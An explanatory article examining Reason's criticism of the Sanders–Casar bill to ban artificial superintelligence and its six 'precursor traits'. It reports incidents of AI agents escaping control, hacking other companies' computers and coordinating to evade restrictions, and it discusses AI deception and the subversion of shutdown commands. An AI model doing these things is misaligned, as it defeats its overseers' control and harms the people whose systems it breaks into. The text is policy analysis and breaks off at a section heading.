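# Reason's Criticism of Bernie Sanders' Proposed Ban on Superintelligence

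## What did Reason criticize, and why did the question come up in November 2026?

On 19 November 2026, the American magazine Reason published an article criticizing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced in Congress that September. The bill is meant to stop anyone from building machines more intelligent than people. According to the article, the bill would also outlaw the AI systems that companies are running now because of what later systems might do, regardless of whether current ones have caused harm. The bill has not become law.

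Reason is a libertarian magazine with the motto "Free Minds and Free Markets". Libertarians want the state to do little beyond protecting people from force and fraud, so the magazine was unlikely to support a bill that creates a new federal department and new crimes. Del Schlangen is open about this attitude in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI for What Tomorrow's AI Might Do*, remarking that the sponsors offer the bill as a way to save humanity, "which, naturally, requires creating a new Cabinet department". But Schlangen mostly criticizes the bill's wording, which readers of any politics can check.

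Sanders, 85, is an independent senator from Vermont who has run for president twice. Casar is a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which represents the party's left wing in Congress. Sanders had proposed AI laws before this one. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called for a federal moratorium on AI data centers (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). In June 2026, he introduced a bill to give the public half the ownership of the largest AI companies (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Those proposals dealt mainly with jobs, privacy, electricity bills and the power of a few rich owners. The September bill is also hostile to "Big Tech oligarchs," but its main concern is that people will lose control of AI itself.

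### Superintelligence, frontier AI and recursive self-improvement

Artificial superintelligence is AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most domains. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but nobody calls them superintelligent, because they can only play chess. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), a report from a newspaper that covers Congress, places superintelligence one step above "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), or AI that could equal human reasoning, and treats both as theoretical. Not everyone in the industry would have agreed that AGI was still theoretical. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful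 enough to qualify as AGI. The article also quotes Sanders' definition of superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" and able to operate "independently beyond our control". Sanders fears the combination of these two properties, though either could exist without the other, since a machine could be smarter than any person and still follow instructions, and a much less intelligent one could escape its operators' control.

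Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a frontier system one year may be ordinary the next. People in the field call the companies that build these systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, "frontier labs".

In recursive self-improvement, or RSI, an AI system designs and builds a better system, which is then a better AI researcher too and builds the next, and so on. To make a better AI model, a company's staff think of changes to the design or the training, write the code, run experiments on large numbers of chips, and keep what works. AI can do some of this work.

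How fast such a loop would run depends on whether the research gets harder as the AI researchers get better. If the first new generation takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the intervals are twelve months, six, three and so on, and any number of generations would fit within two years. If each improvement is instead harder to find than the last by just as much as the AI researchers have sped up, every generation takes twelve months. Both cases are idealized, but even a few rounds of halving would leave people less and less time to test each system before its successor arrived.

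An AI that helps human researchers work faster has not closed this loop, since people still choose the direction and judge the results. It is hard to say where help ends and automation begins, and much of the dispute over the bill depends on where that line is drawn. Many people who fear superintelligence expect RSI to be the quickest way to reach it, so they think a ban on superintelligence makes little sense without some control over RSI.

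### What the sponsors feared

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 with a press release and a one-page summary, before they had released its full text. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, listed a permanent ban, a temporary pause, a new federal agency, penalties and a push for international agreements. Sanders and Casar compared the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Walker called Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban on superintelligence.

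The sponsors gave their reasons at more length in the press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. They wrote that they wanted to stop the building of "machines humans cannot control". Sanders argued that it is irresponsible to let AI companies make the technology more advanced when their own leaders say publicly that they do not fully understand it. Rep. Casar said that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

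The sponsors then pointed to recent cases, acknowledged by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in which the companies' AI escaped human control and broke into other companies' computers. They emphasized an incident at OpenAI that became known in July, in which more than a thousand AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) reached the internet and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. They added that people had recently used AI to create new viruses, and inferred that AI could help someone make a biological weapon capable of killing tens of millions. The release does not explain the steps from creating new viruses to making such a weapon.

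The sponsors also argued that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had made safety promises and done nothing meaningful to keep them. Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems outpaced the available safeguards. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. By this account, a legal pause would require roughly what the companies had once offered to do themselves, except that Congress and a regulator would decide when it was needed.

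The loss-of-control incidents on the sponsors' list all involved systems that companies had already built, and none required a superintelligence. Sanders and Casar read the incidents as warnings about future systems, and their bill had to turn those warnings into rules. Reason's objection starts with those rules, which may cover existing systems as well as the future ones that worry the sponsors.

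### From the bill to "Ban RSI"

The two sponsors introduced the full text on Wednesday, 23 September, and the Senate version became S. 5493 of the 119th Congress. Their language had hardened a little since the start of the month. "Scientists have been clear: AI is an existential threat to humanity," Sanders said. He added, in a statement quoted by Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, that a driver heading for a cliff should not just ease off the gas but "hit the brakes." He warned reporters of a possible catastrophe on the scale of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic, and of dangers to democratic institutions and the world's financial system.

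In their press release that day, the sponsors wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", a line Schlangen quoted back at them in November. Casar told reporters the same day, according to Roll Call, that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of the medical breakthroughs the technology might bring. His description doesn't settle what the bill's text would ban.

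Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, where members had failed to agree even on much milder rules. President Donald Trump opposed the idea, though he did not name the bill. At the United Nations that week, he attacked what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described superintelligence as a race that the United States was winning against China.

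The divisions only partly followed party lines or the split between the industry and its critics. Some employees of the leading labs endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer, speaking personally, thought "existential catastrophe" was the most likely result of the present course. Sanders had recently attended an AI conference alongside Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to Trump. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, shares the sponsors' worry about superintelligence and gave them credit for raising it, but he did not endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

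Sanders seems to have wanted to make the ban a campaign issue, whether or not it had the votes to pass. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he told Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. Congressional elections were six weeks away, and possible candidates for president in 2028 had begun to publish their own AI plans. Within a week, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had also taken up RSI. He was preparing a broad AI bill that included a temporary ban on "recursive AI," according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

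It became harder to treat RSI as a worry for later on 5 November, when Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's evaluators, who had unusually close access to the company, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the speed-up probably came from using AI in the research. One would expect to see such a speed-up on the way to RSI, though it is not RSI itself. Some readers took the assessment as a very late warning. Four days later, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full RSI less than a year away, but granted that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

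The day after METR's report came out, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X. The timing suggests he was replying to METR, though the wording alone does not show this. In an interview on the podcast *Machine Gods*, released on 11 November, he said a "skinny bill" that dealt only with RSI would be "a really important priority" for the new Congress and might even win some Republican votes.

The 119th Congress ends at the beginning of January 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses then. Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs, and could change it first. An argument in November about the wording of S. 5493 was therefore in practice an argument about what its sponsors should bring back in the new year. Schlangen opens the article by pointing to a public backlash against AI that is "already shaping policy for the next Congress".

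When asked on the podcast how a ban on RSI would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. He had not published a skinny bill, so the Act's September text was the best available evidence of what "Ban RSI" would mean as law. Eight days after the interview, Reason published Schlangen's reading of that text.

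## What would the bill ban, pause and create?

S. 5493 would impose two bans and a temporary pause, each on a different set of AI systems. One ban covers artificial superintelligence. The other covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning an ability that could lead to superintelligence. The pause covers "advanced" AI systems, which the bill defines by the amount of computation used to train them rather than by their abilities. After the pause, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would decide which companies may build such systems.

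A system can fall under one of these rules but not the others. A small model that could help someone design a nerve agent would have a precursor trait, however little computation its training took, but the pause would not apply to it. A huge model that could only forecast the weather would fall under the pause but neither ban.

The bill's pause applies only to advanced AI systems. On the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, an X user wrongly wrote that "All AI development in the United States will be paused," in a post that received more than 300,000 views. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) reproduced the post in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, where he explained his own opposition to the bill.

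### Two ways to count as superintelligence

The bill has two definitions of superintelligence, and a system needs to meet only one of them. According to Stan, writing for The Next Web, the first is a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the second is a system that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity. Cappelletti (2026) describes both definitions in nearly the same terms in the Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

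Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean something close to beating people in most domains, but a regulator would have trouble applying that definition because people's abilities differ. The average adult cannot read a brain scan or translate Finnish, so an AI could beat the average adult at most tasks and still be worse than the relevant specialist at every one of them. Beating the best human at each task would be much harder. Neither news report specifies which comparison the bill uses.

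Whether an AI exceeds people at "most" tasks also depends on how the tasks are listed. An AI might be better than people at nearly all written office work but bad at managing a project over several months. If project management is one of five hundred office tasks on the list, the AI exceeds people at most of them. But if the regulator divides human thought into five broad domains, and weakness at long projects puts the AI below people in three, the same AI would not exceed people in most domains.

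The definition based on destruction or disempowerment avoids this problem because it makes no comparison with human intelligence. It also ignores what a system is inclined to do, so an AI that had always followed instructions would be illegal if it could disempower humanity. But the AI would need to be able both to make the plan and to carry it out, so a program that could only suggest a plan to a human terrorist would not seem to qualify.

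Nobody can safely test for this ability by letting a system try. Evaluators would have to test for parts of it, such as breaking into computers, deceiving people or staying switched on against the operators' wishes, and then judge whether those parts together threaten humanity. They could easily disagree about that judgment. The trait ban makes it unnecessary, because a system with any one of the parts is banned.

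### From "match or exceed" to "exceed"

The sponsors used a broader definition in their one-page summary of 3 September. The table compares it with the version they introduced on 23 September.

| | Summary, 3 September | Introduced bill, as reported by Stan and Cappelletti |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | "match or exceed" human performance | exceed human performance |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | most domains or tasks (Stan) |
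| Systems below that level | covered if they "can easily be modified" to reach it | no mention in either report |
| Danger to humanity | disempowerment, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" | destruction or disempowerment |

The biggest difference is that the introduced definition drops the word "match". Suppose an AI does better than people at 20 of a hundred varied tasks, equally well at 70, and worse at 10. The summary would have counted it as a superintelligence because it matches or exceeds people at 90 tasks, which is surely a broad range, but the introduced definition does not, because it exceeds them at only 20. The summary would have banned AGI along with anything beyond it. The introduced definition allows an AI that is about as capable as a person, provided that it cannot destroy or disempower humanity and has none of the precursor traits.

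The summary's phrase about easy modification would also have required developers to consider what other people could quickly turn a model into, as well as what it could do on release. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has the weights can train the model further or connect it to new tools. It is less certain that the sponsors dropped this phrase than that they dropped the reference to systems that equal human ability. Both reports describe a system that exceeds human ability and don't mention one that equals it, but a short news report can easily leave out a qualification like the one about modification. It is similarly uncertain whether the sponsors dropped the words about undermining the US government.

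These changes would not have satisfied Marcus. He could see a case for a temporary pause, perhaps lasting several years, and he had told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. But on 3 September he objected that the ban was permanent and that the United States would impose it on itself alone. The bill as introduced would still ban superintelligence permanently, whether or not other countries did the same.

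The bill as a whole did not necessarily become narrower. In its first press release, Sanders' office mentioned a ban on systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" but did not list the abilities. By 23 September the sponsors had a list of six, and the bill would ban a system with any one of them, even if it fell far short of superintelligence.

### The six precursor traits

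The bill defines a precursor trait as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. As Reason quotes it, the first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. This is the trait closest to recursive self-improvement. Because either capacity is enough, a system that doesn't do the research itself could still qualify by making human researchers much faster. The quoted words include no threshold for "greatly", so it is unclear from them whether a system qualifies if it helps a team finish a year's research in nine months, or only if the team finishes in three.

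Hacking is another of the six abilities. The sponsors describe it as being able to "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers", which fits the break-ins they had cited on 3 September.

Roll Call names three more, beginning with the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In AI safety, uplift means how much more a person can do with an AI than without it. Researchers can measure it by giving two similar groups the same task, with only one allowed to use the AI, and comparing the results. An AI that repeats textbook chemistry provides little uplift to someone who owns a textbook, but one that finds the mistake in a failed synthesis may provide a lot. Almost any system that is good at chemistry will provide some uplift, so it would matter a great deal whether the law set a minimum.

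The list also includes the capacity to deceive humans. Deception ordinarily means getting someone to believe what one has reason to think is false, so the false statements chatbots often make by mistake don't count. An AI might deceive someone because a user asks it to play a con artist, or it might do so unprompted to hide something from its operators. The second case is much more worrying for anyone trying to keep control of AI, but both require the same basic skill, and the trait as reported is the ability to deceive, whether or not a system tends to do it.

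The sponsors' section-by-section summary, an official guide to the bill, treats a system's capacity to modify its own functions as a warning sign, according to Stan. The word "functions" is broad enough to cover several kinds of change. An AI could start a training run that changes its own weights, which would broadly alter what it knows and how it behaves. It could also rewrite its standing instructions or write itself a new tool for searching files. Changing the weights is much closer to recursive self-improvement, while the other two changes could be minor conveniences.

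The remaining trait is probably the ability to resist being shut down. On 3 September, Sanders' office gave "subverting shutdown commands" as its example of a banned ability. The summary Sanders and Casar released that day listed it alongside "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks" as a dangerous capability that the new agency would help remove, and hacking ended up among the six traits. A system could subvert a shutdown command by ignoring it, disabling the program that delivers it, or copying itself to another machine beforehand.

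The bill's two definitions help explain why the list includes abilities that don't make an AI any smarter, such as helping to design a nerve agent. Automated research and self-modification are ways AI might come to exceed human ability. An AI might use weapons design, hacking, deception and resistance to shutdown to disempower humanity. A system with all four of those would be much more dangerous than a system with one, but the bill does not require a combination.

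Casar, one of the bill's sponsors, drew reporters' attention to the trait ban on the day he introduced the bill, according to Roll Call. How far the ban reaches depends on how one reads words such as "capacity" and "automate", and Reason's criticism of the bill starts with that ambiguity.

### Developing, possessing, funding and deploying

The trait ban would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of the traits. Reason notes that deployment includes both internal and external use. The 3 September summary had mentioned only developing and deploying. Stan likewise describes the superintelligence ban as a ban on building or deploying it.

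Because the bill covers possession and funding, it would apply to some people who have never trained a model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights has a copy they can run without the developer's help, so they would naturally count as possessing it. Someone who uses a chatbot on a company's website has no copy and would not ordinarily be said to possess the model. "Fund" would most obviously cover investors who pay for a lab's training runs, but it might also cover a foundation that gives a grant to a university group, if the group's system had one of the traits.

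The bill covers internal deployment, which closes a large gap. An AI company can use a new model internally long before releasing it, and may never release it. If an AI were speeding up AI research, it would be doing so inside the lab. A law that applied only to public release would let a company use such a system to build the next one, and then use that one to build another.

As Reason describes it, the trait ban has no minimum amount of computation, no exemptions and no start date. The bill's computing threshold is part of its definition of an advanced AI system, which determines what the pause covers. By default, a federal law takes effect when the president signs it, so unless another clause says otherwise, the ban would immediately apply to systems of any size, including those that companies and individuals already had.

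This would catch some people the sponsors presumably did not want to punish. Safety researchers sometimes train a small model to deceive so they can test whether their methods detect it. Security companies use AI that can break into computers to find weaknesses in their clients' systems before criminals do. Both would need an exemption if the trait ban applied to them. Exempting models trained with less than a set amount of computation would protect the researchers, but it would also let through a small model that was good at designing pathogens. There is therefore some reason for a ban on dangerous abilities to have no minimum size, though the lack of exemptions is more serious without one.

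### How much computation makes a system "advanced"?

The pause works differently. Stan reports that the section-by-section summary defines an advanced AI system as one trained with 10^25 or more operations. An operation is one calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. A chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would take almost 800 years to reach that total, while 10,000 such chips working together would take about 29 days.

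Developers can estimate the total before they start training, using a standard formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers in a model. Tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each a short word or part of a longer one. The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to process the token. The training program then works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations.

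Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) operations, or 1.2 × 10^25. That is just over the threshold, so the pause would apply. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 7.2 × 10^23 operations, about a fourteenth of the threshold. Its developer could keep working during the pause, and could increase the training text more than tenfold without reaching the threshold.

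A small change in training could determine whether the pause applies to a model near the limit. If the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model used 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, the total would fall to 9.6 × 10^24 and the pause would no longer apply. The model would probably be slightly weaker, but there is no reason to expect a sudden change in abilities at 10^25. Any numerical limit has this defect, and a company that wanted to keep working would have an obvious reason to stay just below it.

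The design of the model also matters, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and the formula should count only those. A model with a trillion parameters that used 40 billion at a time would need about 4.8 × 10^24 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens. It would fall under the threshold despite being ten times the size of the model that went over.

The formula also covers only the initial training on text. Developers then usually train a model further by having it attempt problems and rewarding good answers, which can take a lot of computation because the model has to generate each attempt. A developer may also train a small model on the answers of a much larger one. The small model benefits from computation that went into the large one, so a legal definition would have to specify whether any of that computation counted toward the small model's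 total.

A computing threshold has a great advantage: a company and its regulator can tell before training whether a model is covered, by counting chips and hours or parameters and tokens. Tests for deception or weapons uplift can't be run until a model exists. But computation is an indirect measure of danger. As researchers find more efficient ways to train, developers can get the same abilities with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold will miss systems it would once have caught. It can also cover harmless systems as large training runs become routine.

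An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, sets a higher threshold for an advanced system, at more than 10^26 operations, according to a summary by Congress Docket, a site that tracks legislation. The 100-billion-parameter model in the example would fall well short of that. S. 2938 also allows a different definition if the secretary of energy proposes one and Congress approves it, so the threshold could change with the technology without a wholly new law.

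### When the pause would end

Stan reports that the pause would start immediately and last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The sponsors' September summary also called for "model review processes" to be in place. Neither account gives an end date.

Meeting those conditions could take a long time. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and the department opened the following March, largely by absorbing 22 existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have much less to absorb. It would have to recruit people who understand frontier AI, many of whom work for the companies it would regulate and earn more than any government pays. Federal agencies also normally publish a draft of a major rule, invite comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect, which often takes more than a year.

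"Fully staffed" is an odd condition, because large organizations nearly always have vacancies. Taken literally, it might never be met. A president who wanted the pause to continue could leave posts empty, and one who wanted it over could quickly fill them with people who favored loose rules. The sponsors presumably avoided a fixed date because, if the pause ended after, say, eighteen months whether or not there were any rules, companies would have a strong incentive to delay the rules. But without a fixed date, nobody can predict how long the "temporary" pause would last.

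The pause would stop the development of advanced systems. The reports do not describe it as an order to switch off models that companies have already trained, so on its own it would seem to leave those models on the market. The trait ban also covers possession and deployment, so a company with a large model on sale in 2026 would have more to fear from the list of traits than from the 10^25 threshold, at least at first.

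### What the Department of Artificial Intelligence would do

Casar defended the idea of a regulator by telling reporters that relying on companies' voluntary commitments, based on their own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". He and Sanders propose a cabinet-level department, like the departments of Energy or Transportation. It would make the rules with independent scientific and technical advice from a board of AI experts.

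After the pause, any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The requirement is roughly like the one for national banks in the United States, which need a federal charter before they can open and remain under the supervision of the regulator that granted it. A chartered AI company would still need the department's approval for particular systems.

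A chartered company that trained a model with 300 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would use 5.4 × 10^25 operations, so the model would be an advanced system. Under the rules that Roll Call describes, the company would submit a plan to the department before development began. The department would then monitor the model for dangerous capabilities during training and testing, as the sponsors want it to do at every stage of a frontier system's life. The company would need final approval before releasing the model to the public. In some cases, a violation could bring up to 20 years in prison.

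The department could learn from the plan how much computation the company intended to use, what data it would train on, and how it meant to keep the model from escaping or falling into the wrong hands, but not exactly what the model would be able to do, because developers do not fully know that until they test it. If a serious danger appeared halfway through training, the company would have a dangerous system in its own data center before the review for release. Monitoring during development is meant to catch such dangers earlier.

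Under the bill, the department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. For lesser dangers, such as an ability to subvert shutdown commands, it would supervise the removal of the ability. The company could presumably keep the rest of the model, although the reported wording of the ban on these precursor traits does not give it a period in which to fix the system.

Removing an ability from a model is hard. A developer can leave material about pathogens out of the training data, or train a finished model to refuse questions about them. Refusal is the weaker method because the knowledge may still be in the model, and a user might get at it with a cleverly worded question or a little more training. The department would need to decide whether a model that refuses to do something still has the capacity to do it. Some abilities are also hard to separate from useful ones. A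 developer could remove much of what a model knows about nerve agents and leave it a good programmer, but removing its ability to speed up AI research would probably make it a worse one.

### Agreements with other countries

The bill would make it US policy to prevent anyone in the world from developing superintelligence. The department would have to work with the State Department to seek international agreements on a ban. The sponsors' summary also mentions coordinating with allies and using export controls, which could, for example, restrict sales of the chips needed for large training runs.

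The government would have to seek these agreements, but the domestic pause and bans would not depend on them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international deal. They worry that American companies would stop while foreign ones carried on, and the world would get the same dangerous systems a little later, from developers Congress cannot regulate. Marcus had made a similar objection to a unilateral ban. The usual answer is that if every country waits for the others, none will ever stop, and that the United States would be in a better position to ask for restraint if it were already showing some. The strength of that answer depends largely on China, and the bill came out in the week of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Sanders called on Trump to seek limits on AI with Xi, including a ban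 on superintelligence. Khanna, who was then preparing his own AI bill, asked for a more modest agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

Large training runs would be easier for inspectors to detect than precursor traits. A training run of 10^25 operations needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors who could visit data centers and examine their records would have a reasonable chance of finding one. To check for precursor traits, they would need access to the models themselves, which governments and companies guard closely, and a small model with one of the traits could fit on a single hard drive.

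## What does Reason argue, and does it read the bill correctly?

Schlangen's main argument in Reason is about AI that does AI research, and it depends on a sentence from the sponsors' own press release. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The bill bans any system that displays even one of the six precursor traits.
2. One of those traits is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of" AI research and development.
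3. The sponsors say that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".
4. Therefore, by the sponsors' own account, the bill bans today's AI.

Schlangen briefly makes the same argument about hacking, which is also on the list. In the same press release, the sponsors wrote that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". If one trait is enough, either version of the argument works, but the sponsors would find the hacking version harder to answer.

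The headline's "Today's AI" is too broad because it includes systems like spam filters, which nobody thinks can automate AI research. In the article, Schlangen concludes more carefully that the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier labs develop today. That is still a startling claim, since those labs make ChatGPT and its main rivals.

Schlangen's general complaint is that the bill "appears to ban systems for what they could do" rather than for harm they have done. A model that can break into a hospital's computers is itself a danger to the hospital, while a model that speeds up AI research may never hurt anyone, and the sponsors want to ban it because of what it might help to build. The second half of the headline, "for What Tomorrow's AI Might Do", fits the concern about speeding up research well but doesn't really fit the concerns about hacking or weapons design.

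Reason also criticizes details of the bill's drafting. It points out that the term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once, without a definition. It also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to break the law.

### Is one trait enough?

Schlangen assumes that every listed trait counts automatically. But the bill's definition of a trait also includes the words "could lead to" superintelligence, so a defense lawyer would probably argue that prosecutors must prove both that the system has a listed trait and that the trait could lead to superintelligence in that system.

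The difference would affect Pluribus, a program that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook built in 2019. It beat professional players at six-player poker, partly by bluffing. The ban might well apply to Pluribus on Schlangen's reading, because bluffing deceives the other players and the ability to deceive humans is a listed trait. It would not apply on the defense lawyer's reading, because nobody expects a poker program to lead to superintelligence.

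Courts sometimes read a broad definition in light of the term it defines. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used a law against chemical weapons to charge a woman who spread irritating chemicals on the doorknob, car door and mailbox of her husband's lover. Read literally, the law's definition of a chemical weapon covered what she did. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction, partly because no ordinary person would call what she did chemical warfare. But the Court was also worried about the federal government taking over the prosecution of local crime, a concern that would not help an AI company much.

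The defense lawyer's reading would exempt Pluribus, but its extra test would do little for a frontier lab. The word "could" makes the test easy to meet, and an AI that greatly accelerates AI research is the standard example of something that could lead to superintelligence.

A third reading would be worse for them. If the six traits are only examples, the ban might also cover any unlisted characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, such as a good long-term memory or skill at planning. Schlangen treats the list as complete. A court probably would too, because under the rule of lenity judges resolve serious doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor.

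Other accounts of the bill mostly agree with Schlangen that one trait is enough for a system to be banned. Roll Call also describes a ban on systems that display the traits. Before the text came out, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders had described the ban as covering superintelligent systems "or systems that have dangerous abilities", which makes dangerous abilities a separate ground for a ban. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. That sounds more like monitoring than prohibition, though a regulator could watch for a trait because the law bans it.

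Congress has written a less severe test of this kind before. The 1994 federal assault weapons ban generally covered a semiautomatic rifle with a detachable magazine only if it had at least two listed features, such as a pistol grip and a bayonet mount. A manufacturer could remove one feature and keep selling the gun. Under Sanders' bill, an AI company would have to make sure its model had none of the six traits.

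Schlangen and Roll Call both use the word "display". If the bill does too, prosecutors might need evidence that a system had shown the ability in testing or use, not just a suspicion that it had the ability. That would narrow the ban a little, but it would also give companies a reason not to test their models for dangerous abilities, which the sponsors do not want.

### What does it mean to automate research?

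Schlangen's argument about research works only if "automate" means the same thing in the bill as in the press release. The trait the bill describes is the capacity to automate "the process of" AI research and development, while the press release uses the looser phrase "automate research". A bank that installs cash machines has automated withdrawals, but not the process of banking.

One could read the trait as covering any system that automates any part of the process. That reading would include programs researchers used long before ChatGPT to try hundreds of training settings overnight and keep the best. Those programs automate a part of AI research that people used to do by hand, and no one worries about them.

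At the other extreme, the ban might cover only systems that do the whole process without any human involvement. A company could then avoid it by having an employee choose the research question or approve the chip budget. This reading can't be quite right either, because people call a car factory automated even when hundreds of people still work there. A court would probably choose a reading between the two, perhaps one that covers systems that can do most of the work with little human direction.

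The words "greatly accelerate" are a reason to read "automate" fairly strictly. An AI can hardly speed up research without doing some part of it. If doing a part were enough to "automate" research, that word would already cover nearly every system that greatly accelerates research, and the sponsors would not have needed "greatly accelerate." Courts try to avoid readings that make some of a law's words pointless. It would also be odd to ban a system that automates one trivial step while allowing one that makes the whole process moderately faster.

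Schlangen dismisses this difficulty by saying that "automate" "needs no adverb", which is grammatically correct. But the sponsors put "greatly" before "accelerate", presumably because they did not want to ban every small improvement, and reading "automate" to include partial automation would ban many of those improvements anyway.

How much of the research an AI does is a different matter from how much faster the research goes. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, an economic model of such speed-ups, traces AI's effect on a field to the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. A simple case shows how these interact. Suppose the tasks in a project follow one another, and people do whatever the AI doesn't, at their old pace. Then

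speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ p)

where s is the share of the work the AI does and p is how many times faster than people it does that share. An AI that did half the work ten times as fast would make the project about 1.8 times as fast, so a job of twelve months would take less than seven. Making the AI faster still would not help much, because people would need six months for their half even if the AI finished its own in an instant. And an AI that did all the work at a human pace would have automated research completely without accelerating it at all.

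So one of the two verbs in the trait can apply without the other. The AI that does half the work may have greatly accelerated the process, but it has not automated it on any strict reading.

Schlangen acknowledges that people could debate whether the doubling METR found at Anthropic amounts to "greatly" accelerating research. METR attributed most of the increase to AI, but not necessarily all of it. If AI caused all of the increase, it halved the time needed for a given improvement. If AI caused only slightly more than half of the increase, the pace would have risen to nearly one and a half times its old level even without AI, so AI cut the time by about a quarter.

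A saving of a quarter to a half would be great in most industries. At the upper end, a car company could design a new model in six months instead of twelve. But someone who fears RSI may be thinking of a tenfold speed-up or more, which makes a doubling look modest. Without a threshold for "greatly", a lab's lawyers could not tell the company in advance which view a court would take.

This weakens the research version of the argument. If "automate" means doing most of the process, a model that still needs people to direct it might not qualify. The argument that the bill bans it would then depend on "greatly accelerate", which Schlangen concedes is debatable. The bill might ban that model, but this is less certain than Schlangen's wording suggests.

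### Does it matter that the bill leaves RSI undefined?

The missing definition of RSI matters less than Schlangen implies. The clause that bans systems does so based on their traits, so prosecutors would have to prove that a system had one of those traits and would never need to prove RSI. Laws leave most of their words undefined, and judges give those words their ordinary meaning, or their technical meaning if the subject is technical. If the bill had banned RSI by name, the missing definition would be a serious fault, because people would reasonably ask whether one round of improvement counted as RSI, and whether the process still counted if a human approved each new version.

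Schlangen has a better point about the trait that the bill defines instead of RSI. RSI is a loop in which each system builds a better successor, but the trait is an ability that a system could have without any such loop. If a team used a model to halve the time needed for one project, then retired the model and built nothing further with it, the model would arguably still have had the trait.

*When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, is about using AI to accelerate AI research. It mentions the old idea of AI "contributing to the development of even more capable AI". Researchers have good reason to study such contributions, which could give early warning of RSI. But a ban on any such contribution would cover a lot of ordinary programming help, and "greatly accelerate" is the only phrase in the trait that keeps most of that help legal.

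The difference between the loop and the trait became politically important in November, when Casar posted "Ban RSI" and then offered this bill as an example of how to do it. On *Machine Gods* he argued that the country could not let RSI go "unabated" "until we have better control on the situation", according to the interview transcript that Reason links to. The bill would ban an ability that comes before AI can build its own successors, which is what a listener might suppose he wanted to stop. Casar could argue that a law that took effect only once the loop was running might come too late, but he would then be accepting that the ban reaches systems well short of RSI, which is Schlangen's complaint.

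### Is the sponsors' press release evidence of what the bill means?
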